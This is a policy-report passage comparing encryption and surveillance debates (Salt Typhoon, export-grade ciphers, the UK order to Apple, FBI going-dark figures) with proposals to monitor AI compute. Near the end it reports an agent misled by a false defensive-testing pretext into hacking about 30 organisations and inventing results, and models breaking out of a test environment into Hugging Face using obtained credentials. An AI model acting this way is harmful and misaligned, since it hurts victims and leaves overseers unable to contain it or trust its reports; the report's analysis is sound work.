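Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China, reached far more people. In December 2024 The Record reported that the group had stolen vast amounts of data on whom Americans contacted, when and from where, and had intercepted some calls and texts. Its targets included officials from both presidential campaigns. Most of the people whose records it took are believed to live in the Washington area, according to a senior FBI official cited in Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

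The hackers had access for "months or longer", according to SecureWorld (2024), and in December officials thought they were probably still inside some networks. By the end of that month, the White House had counted nine American carriers among the victims. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that investigators later found the campaign had reached more than 80 countries.

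The public evidence does not establish that CALEA let the hackers in, although many people concluded that it had after news reports in October 2024 that the hackers had reached the carriers' wiretap systems. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers copied some information that police had requested under court orders. That information could have told China which of its agents the FBI was watching. But officials had seen only attacks on existing weaknesses in the networks and no new techniques, according to Cybersecurity Dive. ABC News' *FBI tells telecom firms to boost security following wide-ranging Chinese hacking campaign* reports that officials also thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information, not just surveillance records.

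Carriers would have kept the bulk call records even without CALEA, because they use them for billing and running their networks. So far as officials have disclosed, the hackers entered the networks by other routes, and the law only put a valuable target inside. Officials later advised carriers to use more encryption, among other things. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, but a new FCC majority withdrew the ruling in November.

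In 2013 the Washington Post reported another case, in which Chinese hackers who had broken into Google a few years earlier reached a database of court orders for users' accounts. These cases show that intruders can turn an access system against the people it should protect. We can't use them to estimate how likely that is in a given year, because nobody publishes how many interception systems exist, how long each has run or how many breaches its operator has found, and successful intruders try to stay hidden.

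### Export-grade encryption after the export rules

A browser and a web server start a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher. In the 1990s, servers offered strong ciphers for Americans and weak ones for exported browsers. Programmers left the weak ciphers in their software after the export rules changed in 2000, since some old browsers might still need them and modern ones would choose stronger ciphers. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to exploit the weak ciphers that remained.

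In the FREAK attack, someone on the network between the user and the server, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi hotspot, alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for an export-grade key. Export rules had limited these public-key methods to 512 bits, which is weak because they need much longer numbers than ordinary ciphers. A flaw made several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accept such a key even though they had not asked for one. Researchers could break it in about seven and a half hours with $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who had broken the key could use it again.

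Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described a second attack, Logjam, on the method that Diffie and Hellman invented. When Ann and Ben agree on a shared key, they use a public number, which was 11 in the earlier example and 512 bits long in an export-grade connection. Most of the work of finding a secret power depends only on this number, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculation for that number, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

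The third attack, DROWN, could work even against a fully modern connection. The attacker recorded users' connections, then sent thousands of specially made messages to a server that had the same key and still accepted 40-bit export ciphers. Using the server's replies and $440 of rented computing, the attacker could decrypt a small share of the recorded connections. About half of the vulnerable web servers were exposed only because they shared a key with another machine, such as a mail server, that accepted the old ciphers.

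Each research team scanned the internet to see how many servers were open to its attack.

| Attack | Announced | Million most popular sites | Sites with certificates that browsers trust | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% | No figure |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 25% | 22% | 33% |

The scans counted vulnerable servers, not people whose messages someone had read. FREAK also required a flawed browser and an attacker able to intercept the connection. No confirmed criminal use of any of the three attacks was known at the time. Still, the rules had weakened products sold to foreigners for only about a decade, and up to a third of secure web servers, including American ones, were exposed 16 years after the government dropped the rules. The NSA's public website was vulnerable to FREAK.

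### Weak ciphers in mobile data and police radio

Some products had weakened encryption that buyers could not detect, unlike export-grade browsers, whose documentation revealed the weakness. GEA-1, a secret cipher from 1998, protected data between early internet-capable phones and the mobile network. It had a 64-bit key, but *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) found that an attacker had to search only about 2^40 possibilities, because parts of the design interacted in a way that removed 24 bits of strength. The researchers tried random designs of the same type and found none nearly as weak, so the weakness is very unlikely to be accidental. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for the cipher, said it had followed export rules that limited the cipher's strength.

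Few websites encrypted their pages when GEA-1 was new, so a nearby eavesdropper who broke the cipher could have seen most of what a phone's user did online. The standards required manufacturers to drop GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the researchers still found it in models from 2018.

TETRA is a radio system used by police, ambulance crews and power companies in more than 100 countries. Its ciphers were secret, and one of them, TEA1, was intended for commercial users and export. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue disclosed that it had extracted TEA1 from a radio and found a step that reduces the cipher's 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary laptop can try in about a minute. Midnight Blue called the step a backdoor. ETSI, the standards body responsible for TETRA, rejected the word and said export rules had determined the cipher's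 strength.

Some police forces outside western Europe had bought radios with TEA1, and operators of railways and electricity networks used it to send commands to equipment. An attacker could have listened to the police or sent false commands. Neither study established whether anyone had done so, though intelligence agencies that knew about the weakness had good reason to keep quiet. Because the ciphers were secret, the buyers got no independent warning for more than 20 years.

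### Britain's order to Apple

Governments still make secret demands for access. Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can hand over the contents when the law requires it. Its optional Advanced Data Protection stores the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read that data even with a warrant. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help investigators.

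The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice, and Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain that month. The notice reportedly covered users anywhere in the world. After American protests, including President Trump's comparison with China, the British government reportedly withdrew it and issued another for British users only. Apple's first legal case ended, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* that the company went back to court over the second notice.

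Throughout this time, ministers refused to confirm that any notice existed. The information regulator, the ICO, upheld that refusal in February 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). But on 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the tribunal inferred that officials had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice, and found that adversaries would learn little new from confirmation.

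The text of the notice is still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that should take place in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the act lets the government regulate which security features a company offers. A government spokesperson said that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

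As of late November, new users in Britain could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, though Apple had not set a deadline. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen data because of the order. The visible harm is that British users have lost a protection available in most other countries. For 21 months, no minister would discuss whether that loss was justified.

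### The cloud-customer rule of 2024

Compute monitoring would mostly produce records about customers and their use of chips, so its closest precedents are the call records and surveillance requests that Salt Typhoon copied. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the newer name for the Commerce Department's export control office, set out the most detailed American plan for such records in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Its customer identification rule would require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers.

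AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the proposed rule, which would have required providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, e-mail address, telephone number and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet, before opening an account. Providers would also have recorded the IP address, date and time of each login used to manage the account. If the customer was a company, they would have needed similar details about anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. They would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The records would have stayed with the provider, but one stated purpose was to make it easier for law enforcement to request them.

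The rule exempted American customers, but providers first had to make reasonable checks to confirm the status of anyone who claimed to be American. The law firm Steptoe concludes in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* that providers might therefore have applied most or all of the programme to every account holder. It also notes that customer identification rules for banks do not require them to collect payment sources or internet addresses.

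Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyber attacks. The commerce secretary could restrict the accounts of a foreign person, or of people from a whole country, after finding reasonable grounds to think they were using American cloud services for such attacks.

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the Washington think tank ITIF, objected that the government had not presented clear evidence that the rule was needed or would work. It also warned that foreign customers might lose trust in American providers. In an earlier round of comments, others had predicted that skilled hackers would get around identity checks.

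The department appears to have neither adopted the rule nor formally withdrawn it. AGORA's copy from March 2025 still described it as a proposal. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the reports on AI training, but the identity checks came from a separate 2021 order. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* doesn't list the rule in its summary of the 2026 agenda, but that summary covers only rules that affect trade. Since the rule never took effect, nobody knows how many attackers it would have caught or how many honest customers it would have turned away.

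### What compute records would reveal

The 2024 rule focused on identity. Other monitoring plans would add workload records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Companies that host AI models may also keep users' prompts to look for misuse or to comply with a court order. The table shows what someone could learn from each type of record.

| Record | Researchers | Firms | Ordinary users |
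|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who rents large amounts of compute, from where and with whose money | Owners, suppliers and sources of funds | Name, address, payment details and login times |
| Workload records | Size and timing of unpublished experiments | Approximate size of a coming model and when it goes into service | Very little, because the company running the service rents the chips |
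| Retained prompts | Ideas, drafts and unpublished results | Source code, contracts and plans | Questions about health, money, the law, politics or relationships |

Workload records can reveal a lot without access to a customer's data. If a start-up rents 2,000 chips for 30 days and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total is about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold. A competitor who saw the bill would know roughly how large a model to expect and when training ended. Cloud providers already need this information for billing, so a monitoring law would add less to workload records than to identity records. The added risk would come from keeping the information longer or gathering it in one place.

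Prompts are far more sensitive, and parties to lawsuits have already obtained them. In May 2025, the judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. In November the judge told it to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case. Police can also use warrants to get prompts, and foreign governments can demand them from any provider that does business in their country. The British act covers a wide range of communications services, so some cloud providers could probably receive the same type of notice as Apple, and would have to keep it secret.

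Theft is the other danger. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. A central file of companies that rent large amounts of compute would attract spies, as would a register of chip owners. A record of which customers the authorities were investigating would be even more valuable.

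### How purposes widen

The 2024 rule shows how people can find a second use for records before anyone has collected them. President Trump's January 2021 order concerned hackers who rented American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order added reports on AI training, and the Commerce Department combined the two in one proposal. When the department asked the public how the identity rules might affect data protection, many respondents urged it to give police better access to the records of companies that register internet domain names. Providers could also seek an exemption from the identity checks, and voluntarily giving investigators technical evidence would count in their favour.

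A bill on remote access to chips could widen in a similar way. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the version that passed the House covers software that companies run for their customers. This could let the Commerce Department control access to American AI models as well as to rented chips. A company that had checked who rented its chips might then also need to check the far larger group of people who use its models. The FCC's extension of CALEA followed the same process over 11 years and survived court review.

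Extending an old rule to a new service is not always an abuse, since a government may have good reasons for it and legislators can approve it openly. But people who accept a record being kept for one purpose have not accepted its use for another, and reusing a record is easier than creating it.

### Proposed safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

A size cut-off would limit monitoring to large customers. The 2024 rule had no cut-off for identity checks, which applied even to free trials. Someone who rents eight chips for a month performs about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold, so a rule aimed at the frontier could exempt nearly all customers. But a large customer can split its work among small accounts, and a provider can detect this only if it knows enough about small customers to tell whether several accounts belong together. The November 2026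 rule on rented chips has a cut-off, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it is too new for anyone to know whether customers will split their work to stay below it.

Data minimisation means collecting as little as possible and deleting it early. Other services provide good evidence that it works. When a federal grand jury demanded a user's records from the messaging service Signal in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. A cloud provider could likewise keep a customer's monthly total of operations and delete the detailed log. The 2024 rule's retention provisions set a minimum period for keeping records but no maximum. Minimisation also depends on the government's consent. Advanced Data Protection limits what Apple can read, and the British notice is directed at that limit.

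Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it. The processor encrypts its memory so that the owner of the machine can't read what a customer is running, and it issues a signed statement that the protection is on. Nvidia's H100 has this feature. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical queries to a language model, so speed is not a great obstacle. In principle, a chip could confirm one fact about a workload, such as its total number of operations, without revealing the rest.

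Security researchers have found ways around the protection. In October 2025, a team from American universities published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and could fake the statement that Nvidia's protection was on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but a data centre's owner has that access, and in a monitoring system the owner may be the one the inspectors don't trust. Confidential computing would also keep the provider from seeing misuse, unless the chip reported it.

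Under another variation in the proposed rule, cloud providers would look for signs of misuse together without showing one another their customers' data. Joining the group would have counted towards an exemption, but the plan's future became as uncertain as that of the rest of the rule.

Independent oversight has the longest record, mostly from telephone surveillance. In Athens, the regulator imposed fines after the taps had ended and the evidence was gone. In Britain, judges must approve technical capability notices and a tribunal hears complaints, yet the public waited 21 months for confirmation that Apple's notice existed. Outside reviewers can correct a government, but they work slowly and depend on someone bringing them a case. The 2024 rule would have let the Commerce Department assess cloud providers "at its sole discretion as to time and manner", and its assessment provisions named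 no outside reviewer.

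## Official figures and tests behind the threat claims

Supporters of a control that reduces people's privacy or security have to show that it would prevent something worse. From the 1990s, the FBI made much the same case against strong encryption each time. It described a grave crime, predicted that investigators would lose access to criminals' communications, and asked for a change to products that everyone used. Official counts now make it possible to check that prediction. Supporters of compute controls also cite grave harms, but governments have started to test for some of them in advance.

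### The FBI's case in the 1990s

In March 1995 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a House committee that police would soon be unable to understand criminals' telephone calls. He said drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would use telephones "with impunity", according to testimony quoted on a slide from MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory.

Freeh (1996), in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*, told a Senate committee that the spy Aldrich Ames's handlers had told him to encrypt his computer files, that a suspect in a child pornography case had sent encrypted images, and that a drug trafficker had used a telephone encryption device that frustrated a wiretap. A year later, Freeh (1997), in *Encryption*, added the case of a terrorist who had planned to blow up 11 American airliners and whose laptop, seized in Manila, held encrypted files about the plot.

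These cases prove that criminals used encryption, but most of them don't prove that it protected the criminals. Ames was already a convicted spy, and the police had arrested the man with the laptop. Only in the drug case did Freeh say that encryption had frustrated a wiretap. He also described how the FBI had used electronic surveillance to stop a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels while the plotters were mixing explosives. That is good evidence that wiretaps save lives, but encryption had not hindered the surveillance.

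By the FBI's own count, encryption had frustrated only 5 of its court-approved intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. American courts authorised 1,149 criminal wiretaps in 1996, so 12 would be about 1 percent of them, or less if some of the 12 were national security cases. Over three years, the number of computer cases involving encryption or passwords had grown from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 percent of cases with electronically stored information. Freeh did not say how many of the files in these cases the FBI had failed to open.

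Freeh's remedy was to make key escrow, or the similar system called key recovery, the normal form of encryption everywhere. He conceded that some criminals would use other products, but argued that most would use whatever was cheap and common because they also had to communicate with banks and other lawful organisations. The argument was reasonable, but it meant that the measure had to cover everyone. In September 1997 Freeh went further, as McCullagh (1997) reported in *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow*. Law enforcement officials told a Senate panel that every encryption product sold in the United States should have built-in access, "like an airbag in a car". Congress never passed such a requirement.

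### The "going dark" campaign

The FBI's best-known phrase for the problem, "going dark," came later. Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, used it in *Going Dark* (Caproni, 2011) for the gap between the government's legal authority to intercept messages and its practical ability to do so. She complained mainly about internet services that CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, did not cover. Many of them had no interception equipment ready when a court order arrived, and some took months or years to build it.

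Caproni gave two examples. Drug investigators had broken up a cocaine smuggling ring, but could not prosecute its arms trafficking because its leader chose services they could not tap. In a child prostitution case, agents had enough evidence to seek a court order for surveillance of a social network account, but did not seek one because the company could not have carried it out. The man was convicted by other means, though Caproni thought the evidence was weaker and the sentence lighter as a result. She told Congress that solving the problem did not require "fundamental changes in encryption technology".

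By 2015 the campaign had come to centre on encryption, because some companies had stopped keeping any means of unlocking their customers' phones. Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates complained of "warrant proof" data. Her examples in *Deputy Attorney General Sally Quillian Yates Delivers Oral Testimony* were a child pornographer, a gang member, terrorists planning an attack and a kidnapper.

The forecast in 2015 was more careful than in 1995. In the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Going Dark* (2015), a senator asks the FBI's director, James Comey, to state "without equivocation" that Americans will die unless the problem is solved. Comey declined to say he was certain of that, but said that interception was becoming steadily less effective and that he could imagine a future in which it was useless to him. Yates wanted each company to find its own way of complying with court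 orders and did not ask for one compulsory design. But a company that can open a suspect's phone can open anyone else's phone of the same model, so even this milder request would have affected every customer.

In early 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) reports that a senior FBI official, Amy Hess, told the Justice Department's inspector general, who later examined the bureau's handling of the phone, that the FBI had seen it as "the poster child case" for winning the wider argument. The government dropped the lawsuit after an outside company found a way into the phone. The head of the FBI's cryptographic unit was frustrated that the case against Apple could not continue. The phone contained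 only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot.

The inspector general concluded that the FBI's testimony to Congress and the court filings were not "inaccurate when made", because the bureau could not yet open the phone (Fortune, 2018). But officials had wrongly assumed that the FBI's technical units were telling one another what they could do.

### What the wiretap counts show

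Since 2000, prosecutors have had to report each criminal wiretap in which they encountered encryption and whether it kept them from reading or hearing the messages. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes the totals every year. For 2000, it reported 22 wiretaps with encryption, and officials obtained the plain text in all of them. The office's 2012 figures were the first to include a wiretap in which encryption kept officials from obtaining the plain text, 17 years after Freeh's forecast.

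The numbers then rose quickly, according to the office's *Wiretap Report 2015*, *Wiretap Report 2019*, *Wiretap Report 2024* and *Wiretap Report 2025*. The last column of the table gives the wiretaps that officials could not decipher as a share of all those that judges authorised.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption met | Not deciphered | Share not deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
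| 2012 | 3,395 | 15, plus 7 from earlier years | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 13.6% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 20.2% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23.2% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28.0% |

These figures were awkward for the FBI in 2015, when it was telling the Senate that it met the problem every day. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research centre at George Mason University, examined the reports up to 2014 and found that encryption had complicated only "a minuscule percentage" of wiretaps. That was true but soon went out of date, because the problem grew as Freeh had predicted, though later than he said it would. By 2025 encryption was defeating more than a quarter of authorised wiretaps, and officials failed to read the messages in 93 percent of the cases where they met it.

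The share has risen partly because the number of wiretaps has fallen by 58 percent since 2015. If judges had authorised as many in 2025 as in 2015, the same 486 failures would have been 12 percent of the total. But the table probably understates the share, because prosecutors had not filed usable reports on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps, and any encryption in those is missing from the count. Excluding those 329 wiretaps raises the share to 35 percent.

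The totals also don't show how much officials lost in each case. A suspect whose app messages are unreadable may still make ordinary calls on the same phone. Officials reported 5,633 arrests from wiretaps that ended in 2025, up from 4,448 in 2015, although they had obtained fewer than half as many wiretaps. A few large investigations can shift arrest totals, but wiretaps remain useful.

The crimes also differ from those in the testimony. Drugs were the most serious offence under investigation in 75 percent of wiretaps in 2000, 79 percent in 2015 and 51 percent in 2025. Homicide and assault made up about 6 percent in 2025. Terrorism is harder to assess because the reports leave out national security wiretaps, which a separate court approves in secret.

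### Wiretaps that nobody requested

Yates explained the low counts to the Senate in 2015 by saying that preparing a wiretap application takes so much time that investigators do not apply when they know the messages will be unreadable. She said this made it impossible to give hard numbers. Emptywheel's *FBI Still Not Counting How Often Encryption Hinders Their Investigations* quotes written answers in which she added that the reports capture only the "extremely rare instances" in which encryption takes investigators by surprise. An FBI spokesman told reporters in 2016 that agents "do not waste their time on fruitless endeavors" (The Washington Times, 2016).

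The explanation is plausible, and Caproni's child prostitution case is a documented example of agents who did not apply. It means that the published share is a minimum and the real loss could be much larger. If encryption had caused the whole fall in wiretaps since 2015, officials would have lost the 2,413 they no longer requested and the 486 they could not decipher, together 70 percent of the 2015 total.

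But there are other reasons for the fall. The Drug Enforcement Administration obtained 741 fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2024, more than the entire net drop that year, and said it had been clearing a backlog in 2024. The Department of Homeland Security blamed government shutdowns, changed priorities and staff losses. Neither agency mentioned encryption in the explanation the courts published.

The reply also makes the FBI's claim hard to test, because both a low count and a high count would be consistent with it. The bureau could have solved this by recording each time agents decided against a wiretap because of encryption. Senators asked for such figures in July 2015. That September, The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reported that a Justice Department lawyer agreed officials had to give "the sense of a scale", but he did not give one.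 In January 2016 the FBI told the senators that it was still working on better ways to collect the data.

Critics also objected that the FBI was counting only the access it had lost. In *‘Going Dark’ Versus a ‘Golden Age for Surveillance’*, Swire and Ahmad (2012) argued that other kinds of data had made surveillance easier overall. A mobile phone sends its location to the network all day. Phone companies and internet services keep records of whom their customers contact, and other businesses keep detailed records of what people buy and read. In the 1980s, the police would have needed a team of officers to follow a suspect as closely.

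Such records can replace only some of what a wiretap provided. Yates recalled that, as a prosecutor, she had learned from wiretaps of plans to kill witnesses, in time to prevent the murders. A list of calls would not have revealed those plans. Swire and Ahmad's argument therefore answers the claim that police are going dark in general better than it answers the claim that they have lost a particular kind of evidence.

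### The count of locked phones

The FBI eventually produced a large number, for phones rather than wiretaps. In January 2018 its new director, Christopher Wray, said that in the previous fiscal year the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search. ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones* quotes him as saying that each was "tied to a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim, a specific threat".

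In May the FBI admitted that the figure was wrong. It blamed programming errors that caused "significant over-counting" from three databases, according to *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018). Officials did not give a corrected number. The Washington Post reported an internal estimate of about 1,200, and The Washington Times (2018) cites the Post for a range of 1,000 to 2,000. Wray's figure was therefore about four to eight times the estimated number. Counting the same phones in several databases cannot be the whole explanation, because even if every phone had appeared in all three, there would have been about 2,600 different phones, still above the range.

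An earlier count should have made the bureau doubt the figure. A spokesman told Motherboard that between October 2015 and March 2016, the bureau's examiners had received about 4,000 devices and failed to unlock about 500, a rate of about 1,000 a year. The two counts may not have covered the same devices, but the bureau should have explained an almost eightfold rise in so short a time before the director used the later figure in speeches.

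The corrected figure still represents a real problem, since more than a thousand locked phones could contain evidence of serious crimes. The mistake mattered because the FBI was asking for new powers and nobody outside it could count the phones to check the number.

### The threat case for compute controls

The security argument for controlling AI chips concerns larger harms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have civilian and military uses. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation campaigns for the Chip Security Act. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang used to run Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

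They expect capable AI to help terrorists and other small groups do what only powerful states could do before. A model with an expert hacker's skills could help such groups attack power grids or water supplies, and one with a virologist's skills could help them make a biological weapon. They also worry that people could lose control of an AI system, especially if developers let AI systems do the research that produces their successors faster than anyone can check it. A country that reached superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, might dominate every other country or lose control of the AI.

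Like Sastry and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium. They want states to control advanced chips in the same way, by tracking shipments, keeping inventories and adding location checks. They also propose protecting model weights from theft and having AI companies screen for misuse, the way DNA synthesis firms check orders for known pathogens.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is imperfect. Physics sets a rough minimum for the uranium a bomb needs, whereas the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Highly enriched uranium also has few civilian uses, while the same chips can serve both hospitals and hackers. Strict limits on chips would burden honest users more than limits on uranium do, and may work for less time. The harm from nuclear weapons was beyond dispute after 1945, whereas the worst harms from AI are still forecasts.

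The argument resembles Freeh's in moving from a terrible possibility to a control on a general technology. But key escrow would have covered everyone who made a call or sent an e-mail, whereas chip tracking mostly affects the companies that buy advanced chips in bulk. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would not notice the tracking.

### Treaties that would monitor chips and restrict research

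Some proposals would go further. In November 2025 MIRI, the institute that favours strict international limits on AI, published a draft treaty to prevent the early creation of superintelligence. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the first American reporting threshold. They would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and restrict research into more efficient AI training.

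At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. MIRI sets its cluster limit this low partly because training methods may improve and hidden clusters may be hard to find. But Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, needs 18 to 35 H100s just to load. A university or company running its own copy would therefore need a monitored cluster, even if it never trained a model. The treaty would still not apply to most people's computers, but it would cover many more organisations than a rule aimed at the largest developers.

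The limits on research are meant to slow the efficiency gains that would make the cap on operations outdated. They are the part of the treaty most like the American attempts to restrain cryptography research in the 1970s, which had little effect even within one country. They would also be the hardest part to verify, because inspectors who can count chips still cannot see what a mathematician is working on.

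Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses would hold, and rely on deterrence instead of a ban. They think states will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This approach also depends on monitoring, because a government that misjudged what a rival's data centre was doing might attack without cause. They therefore recommend openness about data centres and clear warnings before any attack.

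### Measured evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best public measurements concern cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had AI models attack a realistic simulation of a company's network and published the results in March 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack over 18 months, and the number of steps they completed grew nearly sixfold. That is equivalent to doubling about every seven months, though a test with a fixed number of steps cannot show such growth for long. No public model completed the whole attack.

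A full attempt cost about £65. If one attempt in ten succeeded, a break-in would cost about £650, so a low success rate would not protect a valuable target for long. But attackers who tried repeatedly would be easier to catch. The NCSC found that the models were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and that they did badly at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once.

In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, four months after the NCSC's report, the strongest closed models completed another simulated attack in most attempts. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser without help. That ability reportedly prompted the disputed government order of June 2026 against two of the company's models.

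Evidence also comes from a real attack campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and named GTG-1002. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state. The attackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests. The agent then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few decisions. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and succeeded against a small number. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work.

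The evidence on loss of control is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated, by obtaining credentials and finding an unknown flaw. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Much of the press said OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject that description and call the incident a failure of containment, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and told them to find paths through computer systems, without reliably enforcing any boundary.

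People who fear loss of control can accept most of this account and still worry. A system that pursues its task through any opening is dangerous whether or not it has intentions, and more capable models will find openings their developers missed. The incident proves that a leading developer failed to contain its models in a test, but it is weak evidence about whether a future system would resist people trying to stop it.

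The threat from biological weapons is the hardest of the three to measure. Evaluators can ask a model difficult questions about viruses, or compare how volunteers do harmless laboratory work with and without its help. The NCSC tested a complete task on a simulated network, but no complete test for biological weapons would be ethical, so estimates of the danger depend more on judgement.

### From a measured ability to a useful control

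The AI evidence is better than Freeh's in one important way. He had a handful of cases and a forecast that official counts did not support for 17 years. Governments can now run the same attack against the same simulated network every few months and see a dangerous ability develop before many criminals use it. Outside experts can question the test's design. Governments can also set conditions in advance, such as having a rule take effect only when models pass a certain test.

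The sources still need checking. Unlike the NCSC, which tested other people's products, Anthropic investigated the misuse of its own product, and outsiders cannot verify its estimate of how much of the work the model did. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI companies need enormous investment and that warnings about dangerous models also advertise how capable the models are. An AI company may therefore have an interest in making the problem look large, as the FBI had with encryption.

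A bigger problem is that the incidents show what AI can do but not that chip limits would help. GTG-1002 shows that AI can do most of the work in an espionage campaign. But the attackers used a model hosted by Anthropic, an American company, so they needed no advanced chips of their own and an export limit would not have stopped them. Anthropic found them by watching how its service was used, which supports monitoring by providers. The Hugging Face incident involved an American developer that was entitled to its chips, and the obvious remedy would have been stronger isolation of the test. Chip limits might slow a foreign developer that is training its own model, but neither incident provides evidence of that.

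Access controls are only one way to reduce the harm. The hacking campaigns seen so far that used AI exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. If fixing these would have protected most victims, a government might prevent more damage by paying for the fixes than by tracking AI chips. Better security would not help against a biological weapon, so supporters of controls have to make their case separately for each danger.

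The encryption debate had the same gap. Encryption defeated 486 wiretaps in 2025, but exceptional access would not have made all of them readable, because some suspects would have moved to foreign or free software without it. The reports do not name the encryption products involved, so nobody can estimate from them how many suspects already used such software.

### Questions to ask about a threat claim

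A reader can test the next claim of this kind, whether it concerns phones, chips or models, with a few questions.

1. Who counted, and can anyone else repeat the count? An agency or company that wants a new rule may still be right, but it should publish its method.
2. Out of how many? A thousand failures could be most of an agency's cases or a tiny share of them.
3. Did the technology cause the harm in the example, or did the criminal merely use it?
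4. What result would prove the forecast wrong, and by what date? If its supporters cannot name one, later evidence will not settle the argument.
5. Would the proposed control have changed the outcome, even after the people it targets had adapted to it?
6. How many people with no connection to the threat would it affect, and would it end if the threat did not appear?

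## Court rulings on code as speech and the 2026 order against two AI models

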